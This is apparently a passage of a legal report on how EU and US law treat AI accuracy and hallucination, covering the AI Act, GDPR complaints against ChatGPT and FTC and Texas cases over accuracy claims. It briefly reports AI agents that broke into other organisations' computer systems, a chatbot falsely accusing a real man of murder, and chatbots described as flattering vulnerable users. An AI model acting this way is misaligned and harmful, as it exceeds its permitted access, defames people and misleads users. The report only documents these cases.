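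Work on the accuracy standard has barely begun. In May 2025 the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a larger standard, according to an entry from DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*). By July 2026 Part 2 dealt with transparency instead, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, contained no general standard on accuracy. DIN lists a separate Part 4 on accuracy as a project that began on 4 August 2026, only 16 months before Article 15 first takes effect.

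This draft, prEN 18229-4, will contain terminology, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard that covers every sector is unlikely to set a maximum error rate for recruitment or medicine. It seems more likely to specify how providers should choose, justify and report their own limits.

Another draft, ISO/IEC 23282, concerns systems that process language. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 23282* describes it as defining evaluation methods and giving guidance on selecting, applying and interpreting them. It could make error rates easier to compare, but a measurement method doesn't determine how many errors are acceptable. The project was approved in November 2023 and was still in development in July 2026. The standards bodies have finished EN 18286, but it covers quality management, which concerns how a provider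 organises its work.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but not to adopt any. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, which could help. For now, a provider that wants to prepare must work out and defend its own metrics and thresholds.

### What providers of general-purpose models must do

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of these duties.

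The information that model providers must give other companies has the closest link to accuracy. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model needs to know where the model tends to fail. But the minimum contents listed in Annex XII of the Act do not include an error rate. Even if the provider supplied one from a general knowledge test, the company would still have to test how well the model reads CVs.

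Article 55 further requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. None of these duties requires them to measure how often a model's ordinary answers are true.

Providers can show that they comply with these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. As Li and colleagues point out, the safety chapter specifies risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not hallucination. They find it unclear whether harm from false answers fits any of these categories.

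Hallucination is still somewhat relevant because Recital 110 of the Act mentions the spread of false content as a possible systemic risk. A provider may therefore have to consider false answers if they could harm society on a large scale, for example by misleading many voters. An occasional wrong birthday would fall far short of this level of harm. The recital also creates no duty of its own, though it guides how the Act is interpreted.

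The Act's ban on manipulative AI does not amount to an accuracy rule either. Article 5 prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Li and colleagues consider this too narrow to cover the subtle ways chatbots mislead people, and ordinary hallucinations are even less likely to be covered.

### The same model as a chatbot and a recruitment tool

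Suppose one company offers a general chatbot and another uses the same model in a tool for ranking job applicants. Both products generate the false statement that an applicant has no degree.

The AI Act does not require any particular level of accuracy from the chatbot's provider, though the false statement may breach the GDPR's accuracy principle. From December 2027, the recruitment tool's provider will have to show that such mistakes are rare enough for the tool's purpose and declare the tool's accuracy to employers, even if both products use the same underlying model.

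Li and colleagues include evaluating CVs among the everyday uses for which the Act does not require accuracy. This is true of a general chatbot that a recruiter happens to use, but not of a tool sold for recruitment. Under Article 25, the recruiter's employer could also take on a provider's duties if it changes the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. It is less clear whether occasionally pasting a CV into a chatbot would count as such a change, but an employer that makes this part of its hiring process takes a greater legal risk than one whose staff try it once.

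The distinction also affects who supervises the product. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive responsibility if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the recruitment tool. If an independent company built the tool, a national authority supervises it.

### Dates and fines

The Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

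| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

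Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the delay to a lack of standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so Article 15 will take effect even if the accuracy standard is unfinished.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for a while. The exemption may not last long for generative AI, because providers often replace the underlying model, which could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

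A breach of Article 15 will carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider for giving it misleading information about a model, but not solely because the model's output misled a user.

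### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no publicly known action under the Act had concerned factual accuracy. Article 15 did not yet apply, so no authority could have enforced it. The Commission's first inquiries into general-purpose models were about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the lab incidents.

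Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They would show how the Commission uses its new powers but would probably reveal little about how it would treat a model that often gives wrong answers.

### Search services with AI answers

The Digital Services Act adds duties for search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, and pay for independent audits. AI answers that give many voters the wrong election date could be such a risk.

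The law contains no general accuracy requirement for search results or AI answers. Li and colleagues show that its mentions of accuracy mostly concern the automated tools that companies use to moderate content and the data that regulators can request about those companies' algorithms.

Even so, the Commission has used this law to ask about hallucinations. In March 2024 it questioned the providers of Bing, Google Search and several social media platforms about the risks of generative AI, including false answers. In May it legally required Microsoft to provide more information about Bing. None of these requests for information was a finding that anyone had broken the law.

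Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits are the starting point for assessing AI built into a very large search engine. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. A search provider should therefore include false AI answers in its risk assessment where they could cause widespread harm, even though neither law sets a maximum error rate.

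## Handling false statements about people under EU data protection law

The AI Act does not require general chatbots to be accurate, but a chatbot's provider must comply with the GDPR whenever the chatbot generates a statement about an identifiable living person. The GDPR calls the provider a controller, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Personal data includes false information about a person, such as an invented birth date.

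It remains unsettled whether a provider breaches the GDPR when its chatbot invents something about a person. The Italian data protection authority investigated the question but passed it to its Irish counterpart, where two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy have also gone.

### What the GDPR requires

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any personal data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Much of the dispute about chatbots concerns the qualification about purpose.

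The accuracy principle applies even if nobody complains. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a provider needs records of what it did to prevent and correct errors. A breach of the principle can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The person concerned can also have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed under Article 16, the right to rectification. The right to erasure in Article 17 applies only on certain grounds, for example if the controller processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs them, and it has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Under Article 18, the person can demand that the controller restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed fact. The controller normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the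 request is complex.

### A model without an editable record

An employer that has recorded someone's birth date incorrectly can find the entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical weights, which spreads each document's influence across them and mixes it with that of other documents. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators it could not feasibly reverse this process for one person's data.

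This makes it unclear what the controller has to correct. The text a user sees about a named person is personal data, however the model produced it. It is harder to say whether the model's weights also contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so whether the weights contain personal data may differ from one model to another.

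Whether a model's weights contain personal data matters when someone asks for a correction. If they don't, a provider that stops the false answer from appearing has arguably done all the correction needed. But if the weights contain the false information, suppressing the answer leaves it in place. A hallucinated claim may not be stored in the weights. The training data may never have included it, and the model may just tend to generate it when someone enters a particular name.

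### Two readings of accuracy

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision of the Italian data protection authority, records that OpenAI defended itself partly by pointing to the purpose of its product. OpenAI said it had told users since the launch in November 2022 that ChatGPT was not an accurate source of information. It said it worked on accuracy because better answers are more useful, not because anyone should rely on them. It also argued that no language model can be 100% accurate and cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the main competitors.

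On this reading, a plausible but false sentence may be accurate enough, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, which here is to generate probable text. The wording of Article 5(1)(d) partly supports this argument. For example, an old address is accurate in an archive of where people lived in 1990 but inaccurate in a company's current mailing list.

Under the other reading, accuracy depends on how users take the answer. The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT, and the taskforce published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* in May 2024. As described in the Italian decision, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processed data to train its model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it thought users would probably take the answers as accurate whether they were or not, so it wanted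 OpenAI to explain how the model generates its answers and how limited their reliability is.

The taskforce wrote that such explanations help users avoid misunderstandings but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024).

The reading based on users' expectations seems more convincing when someone asks who a named person is, because the user wants facts and the provider offers a product that answers questions. Training a model and generating an answer are also separate uses of personal data that can have different purposes. Only the user sees the warning, but the harm falls on the person described, who may never have opened ChatGPT. The argument that the purpose is to generate text has more weight if a user asks for a comic story about a real mayor, since nobody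 would expect the story to be true.

The taskforce's views do not settle the matter. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that they were preliminary and that the national investigations were still under way. Six months after the taskforce gave its views, the Italian authority wrote that the legal question was far from resolved.

### The birth-date complaint

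On 29 April 2024, the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a person. It also complained that the person could not find out what information OpenAI processed about them. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the case soon became a dispute about which country should handle it.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. It works with the other authorities concerned, but the company deals mainly with the lead authority. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about ten weeks before noyb complained.

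noyb asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. The authority first tried to bring about a settlement, and warned in May that it would send the case to Ireland if this failed. In June OpenAI replied to the person's request for access, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The Austrian authority decided in September that the case was not for it alone, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. That was the latest entry around December 2025, when noyb still listed the case as pending, some 19 months after filing it.

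A wrong birth date is a small error but a good test case, because nobody can defend it as opinion or interpretation and the correct date is easy to establish. It also shows the limits of suppression, because a person who wants ChatGPT to give the correct date gains little if the chatbot stops mentioning them.

### The Holmen complaint

The next complaint concerned a far more serious falsehood about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years.

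noyb (2025) filed the complaint with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The story contained true details, including Holmen's home town and the number of his sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. Such details could make the story more believable to people who know him. They also make it hard to argue that the answer was about some other, fictional person.

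Holmen had complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb therefore asked the authority to:

- order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model, meaning train it further, so that it generates accurate results about Holmen;
- temporarily restrict OpenAI's processing of his data during the investigation;
- impose a fine.

An output filter would not satisfy the request for fine-tuning. Deleting the output does not prevent a model from generating the same story again for another user. noyb acknowledged that this had become less likely since ChatGPT began searching the web, but pointed out that the original conversation still existed.

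noyb also argued that OpenAI's warnings about false output amount to an admission that its model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. This probably goes too far. The warnings show that OpenAI knows about the problem, but whether it has taken every reasonable step depends on what it does to prevent and correct errors.

This time noyb tried to avoid the one-stop-shop from the start. It directed the complaint only at OpenAI's American operating company and argued that the Dublin office made no real decisions about the model. A LinkedIn search had found only 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support. The argument did not keep the case in Norway. According to noyb's log, the Irish authority had become the lead by 30 June 2025, and the complaint was still pending around January 2026.

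The Irish authority has acted quickly against an AI company before. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed the following month to stop permanently. Hallucinations are harder to stop than the data collection at issue in that case, because a company would have to restrict what its chatbot answers.

### What the Italian authority decided

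Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023, partly because the chatbot gave false information about people. It suspended the ban in April on condition that OpenAI made changes to its service. In January 2024 it formally charged OpenAI with several breaches, including one of the accuracy principle.

Garante Privacy fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, but not for inaccuracy. It classed the alleged accuracy breach as still continuing when OpenAI's Irish establishment gained recognition in February 2024, citing as evidence OpenAI's description of its accuracy measures as constantly developing. It therefore concluded that it could no longer decide this charge and sent the file to Ireland.

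The authority kept the breaches that it considered complete before February 2024, and divided the fine among them.

| Alleged breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis identified for training before launch, inadequate information about the use of data, and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to notify the authority of a data breach in March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run a public information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
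| Inaccurate statements about people | None (sent to Ireland) |

The decision's list of established breaches omits Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle. The fine therefore set no precedent for punishing a provider over hallucinations, even while it stood. Some accounts of the case are misleading on this point. For example, Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, lists accuracy among the breaches that the authority found, although he later explains the transfer correctly.

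### The annulment in Rome

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome accepted the first, that the Italian authority had no power to decide the case, and annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It did not examine the other nine, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

The GDPR doesn't specify what happens when a company gains an EU establishment during a case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made a final decision. OpenAI's establishment was recognised almost nine months before the Italian decision, so in the court's view the whole case should have gone to Ireland.

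The Italian authority had argued that this rule covered only continuing breaches. According to the opinion, the issue arises "mainly" with such breaches, which the court took to mean that the rule can also apply to completed ones. The court also saw a practical problem with the authority's approach, because an authority, or a court reviewing its decision, would have to examine the nature of each breach before knowing whether the authority had the power to act, and one case could be split between countries. Other European authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

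In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the lawyers Christakis and Monga criticise the ruling for opening a gap in enforcement. They doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If they are right, perhaps nobody can punish the breaches from the time of ChatGPT's launch. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the issue.

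This gap should matter less for accuracy, because ChatGPT continued to make false statements about people after February 2024 and the Irish authority can examine those statements whatever happens to the older charges. In its briefing *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the other alleged breaches as well.

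PPC Land reported in June 2026 that the Italian authority could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. As of late November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* listed no appeal after the annulment, but one may have gone unreported.

The ruling makes a provider's choice of location more important. A company with no EU establishment can face separate cases in many countries, and Christakis and Monga count a dozen authorities investigating the Chinese provider DeepSeek. If such a company gained a recognised establishment in one EU country before the authorities elsewhere reached final decisions, all the pending cross-border cases would move there under the Rome court's reasoning. The other national authorities would keep only limited powers, such as taking urgent provisional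 measures or handling purely local cases.

### How Canada judged the same chatbot

Canadian regulators have found that OpenAI had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information ChatGPT generated was accurate, a conclusion no EU authority has yet reached. The federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the findings of their joint investigation on 6 May 2026.

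The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) assessed whether OpenAI took reasonable steps to make information about people as accurate, complete and up to date as necessary "for the purposes for which it is to be used". Like the GDPR, this test refers to purpose. It shows that regulators can apply such a test without accepting that a chatbot's only purpose is to generate plausible text. But the finding doesn't bind any EU authority.

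The regulators interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, checking among other things how often it warned users about errors. One of their main criticisms was that OpenAI had launched the service without establishing how accurate its statements about people were. They quoted a remark attributed to an OpenAI co-founder that the company went ahead because the models had seemed "a bit more factual" than others in limited evaluations. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but did not dispute the quotation.

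According to PPC Land, they recommended more prominent warnings and an independent assessment of ChatGPT's accuracy about people. They also wanted ChatGPT to link to its sources for personal information and to highlight facts for which it had no source. The independent assessment would probably be the most informative of these measures, but PPC Land does not list it among OpenAI's commitments.

The federal commissioner nevertheless considered the accuracy complaint conditionally resolved. OpenAI had explained that ChatGPT now searches the web before answering questions about people, and the commissioner accepted that this reduces the risk of errors. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, and the regulators considered the newer safeguards without assessing the newer models. Models that search the web can still misreport what they find, as the HalluHard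 test showed.

The regulators also found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their information. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that the regulators thought the newer safeguards had made corrections easier.

### Answering a correction request

A provider that receives a correction request should first try to reproduce the false statement, which may take many tests because a chatbot's answers vary. If a model makes the statement in 1% of its answers, there is about a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 independent tests. It takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The provider should also vary the wording and language of the question, and keep the results as evidence for the data protection authority.

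OpenAI told the Italian authority that it tries to correct a reported error, for example by fine-tuning the model. If correction is technically impossible, it stops the person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers at all. It told the Canadian regulators that it uses blocklists for this purpose.

Blocking is quick and suits a false accusation against a private person such as Holmen. But it removes true information along with the false, so it is a poor remedy for a politician whose birth date is wrong. A block based on a name can also affect everyone else with that name, and it may fail if a user misspells the name or describes the person without naming them.

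A narrower filter could look for the false claim itself, such as Holmen's name in connection with a murder, and leave the rest of the answer intact. The filter would have to recognise the claim in many wordings and languages, though, and it might block a true sentence saying that he never murdered anyone. The provider must also apply any block or filter to every product that uses the model, or an app built by another company could still show the false statement.

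OpenAI also filters the person's information out of the data for future models. This can work if the model learned the falsehood from a website, but not if the model invented it, because then there is no false text to remove. Filtering out true facts could also make false statements more likely. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model tends to guess wrongly about facts missing from its training data, unless it has learned to abstain.

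Retraining a whole model without the disputed data would be more thorough, but it is too expensive to be realistic for individual requests. It would be cheaper for the provider to fine-tune the model on examples in which it answers correctly or says that it has no reliable information about the person. However, the model might then answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly but still generate the murder story when someone asks about crimes in Trondheim. Fine-tuning can also change answers to unrelated questions, and the correction may be lost when the provider releases a new model.

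Retrieval, such as a web search, works best for people with reliable public information about them. It can supply a politician's correct birth date and a link for checking it. It helps less with private people, because the search may find nothing or find someone with the same name. The source may also be wrong, or the model may misreport it. Retrieval doesn't help if the model answers from memory instead of searching, so the provider should make a search compulsory for questions about named people. The provider should also have the model decline to answer when it finds no good source.

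When a model makes a serious false accusation against someone, the provider's safest approach is probably to block the statement immediately, work on a more precise correction, and retest whenever the model changes. It is uncertain whether blocking alone satisfies the right to rectification. A provider that refuses to do more should be ready to explain why the alternatives would be unreasonable, especially if the person wants the statement corrected rather than just blocked.

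The provider must also deal with copies of the statement. Correcting the model doesn't change old conversations that contain the falsehood, as noyb pointed out in Holmen's case. Article 19 requires a controller that corrects or erases data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A deployer that has copied the answer into its own records, such as an employer checking a job applicant, is normally the controller of that copy and must correct it separately.

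## Backing up accuracy claims under US consumer protection law

US law requires companies to have evidence for factual claims before advertising them. This requirement, called substantiation, applies to what a company tells customers about its AI product, not to the product's own answers. If a chatbot makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person, its provider might therefore breach the GDPR without breaking US advertising law.

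Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" nationwide. The FTC has used it against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, and DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". Texas used its own consumer law against Pieces Technologies over an advertised hallucination rate. All three companies settled, so none of the cases produced a court ruling on how much evidence an AI accuracy claim needs.

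### When an accuracy claim is deceptive

A claim is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. An accuracy figure in an advertisement is almost always material, since the company put it there to win customers. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

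An objective claim such as "98% accurate" also implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. The FTC can therefore show either that the figure is false or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it published it. A company that guesses 98% breaks the rule even if a later test confirms the guess. Vague praise such as "the friendliest assistant around" generally needs no evidence, because few people would take it as a statement of fact.

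### Workado's 98% figure

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. Some advertisements gave the figure as 98.3%. The company aimed the product mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and for about a year sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, students in Norway developed the model behind the company's detector for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' tests on academic text and never tested the detector on the marketing text its customers typically submitted.

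The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. On a mix of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

Both figures can be correct. Suppose half the texts in a test were AI-written, and the model correctly identified 53.2% of those and 95.8% of the human-written ones. Its overall accuracy would be 74.5%. If every text were AI-written, its accuracy would be 53.2%. The FTC blurred this distinction in its press release by calling 53% the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content.

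The detector classifies text rather than writing it, so the case was not about hallucination. But a company would make the same mistake if it advertised a chatbot's score on a general knowledge test as the accuracy of a legal research tool.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". Such evidence consists of tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods generally accepted as reliable in their profession. The company needs this evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. The evidence for an old figure may therefore no longer be sufficient if the figure stays on the website after the product or the texts it classifies have changed.

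Workado paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it had to email its subscribers about the settlement. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to add a requirement for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying such testing can be part of a company's evidence but the order already dealt with the problem. A company's own tests can therefore be enough if they are sound.

Customers may never see those tests. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement on its website about the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim, but the final order contains no such requirement.

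### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

The FTC found a testable claim in DoNotPay's advertising even though the company didn't advertise an accuracy figure. DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" demand letters, which are formal letters threatening legal action. In its *Complaint*, the FTC treated these advertisements as an implied claim that the service worked like a human lawyer, for example by applying the relevant law to a customer's situation.

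DoNotPay had not tested this claim. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the legal documents and advice, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. The service relied partly on ChatGPT, and DoNotPay had not trained any of its technology on a comprehensive, current collection of US law.

The complaint also described a case in which the service asked an assault victim for only a short phrase about the incident, then produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning. Subscribers complained that the service ignored important legal issues and produced unusable documents.

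The FTC separately charged DoNotPay with making plainly false claims. The company said one feature could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, but the feature could not do this. To show that this claim was false, the FTC needed to know only what the product could do. The "robot lawyer" claim also failed because the company had never compared the product's work with a lawyer's.

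The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 14 January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming, without adequate evidence, that a product performs like a professional. This restriction covers law, medicine, accounting, translation and many other services.

Workado and DoNotPay both built their products on other people's models, and the FTC pursued the company that made the claim each time. A deployer therefore can't rely on a provider's general test results when it advertises its own product for a different use. A developer also doesn't become responsible merely because another company exaggerates what the developer's model can do. The Norwegian students had published the poor results along with the good ones.

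### Companies that make no accuracy claim

If a provider makes no accuracy claim and clearly warns users about errors, the FTC has no promise to compare with the product's performance.

Such a provider still has to be careful about what its advertisements imply. If an advertisement shows a chatbot giving a patient a confident diagnosis, viewers may reasonably conclude that it diagnoses well. A warning buried in the terms of service would probably not correct that impression. A company can also deceive customers by omitting a fact they need to understand a claim, for instance that a high accuracy score excludes every question the chatbot declined to answer.

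Under this rule, a company that advertises its hallucination rate must be able to defend its measurement method, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that risk. The rule should make published figures more reliable, but it may also lead fewer companies to publish them. If a company publishes no figure, a buyer can ask for an error rate in the contract.

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, whether or not the company has made a claim. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Each part of this test is hard to meet in a case against the provider of a general chatbot. Most wrong answers cause little harm, a warning lets the provider argue that users could have checked the answer, and the same product gives many people useful answers.

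### Why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

The FTC tried a broader approach in 2024 with Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. The agency alleged that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive the public, and that it was unfair to offer a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Neither allegation depended on Rytr having advertised the reviews as accurate. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews.

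Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes as the agency's first action under the plan.

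The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew its customers were using the tool to deceive people. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. On unfairness, the FTC found that the complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers or that any harm outweighed its benefits.

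The new order repeated Ferguson's argument that the theory would apply equally to makers of pencils and word processors. This is a good objection to banning a tool merely because someone might misuse it, but it is less convincing for hallucination, because generative AI tools, unlike pencils, can add false details that their users never asked for.

After the decision, the present FTC is unlikely to treat false output alone as a violation. It could still bring an unfairness case against a product whose wrong answers have seriously injured people, since the Rytr complaint failed partly for lack of such injury. A future commission could also return to the broader approach.

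Support for cases about deceptive claims looks more stable. The FTC approved the final DoNotPay order 5–0 under the previous chair and the Workado order 3–0 under Ferguson. The order that set Rytr aside also cites DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement that will continue.

### The hallucination rate that Pieces advertised

The Texas case came closest to a legal test of a hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies sold software that gave medical staff summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. The Texas Attorney General's Office said in a September 2024 press release that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time.

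Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal. Neither rate covers hallucinations that the company classed as less serious, so a summary could contain several of these without affecting either rate.

It also matters whether a company counts errors per statement or per summary. If each summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements would mean one in about 5,000 summaries, which is 20 times the rate of one per 100,000 summaries. A hospital that doesn't know which unit the company used can't work out how many dangerous summaries to expect. Such low rates are also expensive to support, because a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

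The attorney general found the metrics "likely inaccurate" but did not publish a corrected rate, so the settlement doesn't establish how often the software hallucinated. Pieces denied wrongdoing. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it had reported its rate accurately and that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors by severity. The public evidence against Pieces is therefore much weaker than the evidence against Workado, whose figure the model's own developers contradicted.

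For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about the type of training data or models used, the product's known limitations and the misuses that could make errors more likely, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

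The agreement imposed no fine. It requires more disclosure than the Workado order, since Workado only has to keep its evidence, while Pieces must explain its method to customers or obtain an audit. The explanation lets a hospital ask whether "severe" includes, say, a missing allergy, though it doesn't prove that a figure is right.

### State law and the attorneys general

Texas law can also apply to claims that would be harder to challenge under Section 5. A statement is deceptive in Texas if it could deceive even an "ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person", according to King & Spalding's *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations*. The federal test is based on a reasonable consumer. A short disclaimer might therefore be enough under the federal test but not under Texas law.

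The lawyers Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, report that Texas claims the power to act even if no consumer relied on a statement or was harmed by it. On this interpretation, an old or obscure web page could be enough for a case. A company that changes its model should therefore check for outdated accuracy figures on its home page and in older material, such as archived blog posts and sales presentations.

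In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general also wrote to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies about the output itself, some of which they called "sycophantic and delusional". They asked for independent audits, safety tests before release and a procedure for notifying users who had seen harmful output. They were mainly concerned about chatbots that flatter vulnerable people or reinforce their delusions, rather than ordinary factual errors such as a wrong date. The attorneys general warned that the companies might be breaking existing state laws, but their letter couldn't create a new duty of accuracy.

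### Where the cases stand

| Company | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | None | Final FTC order, due to last until at least August 2045 |
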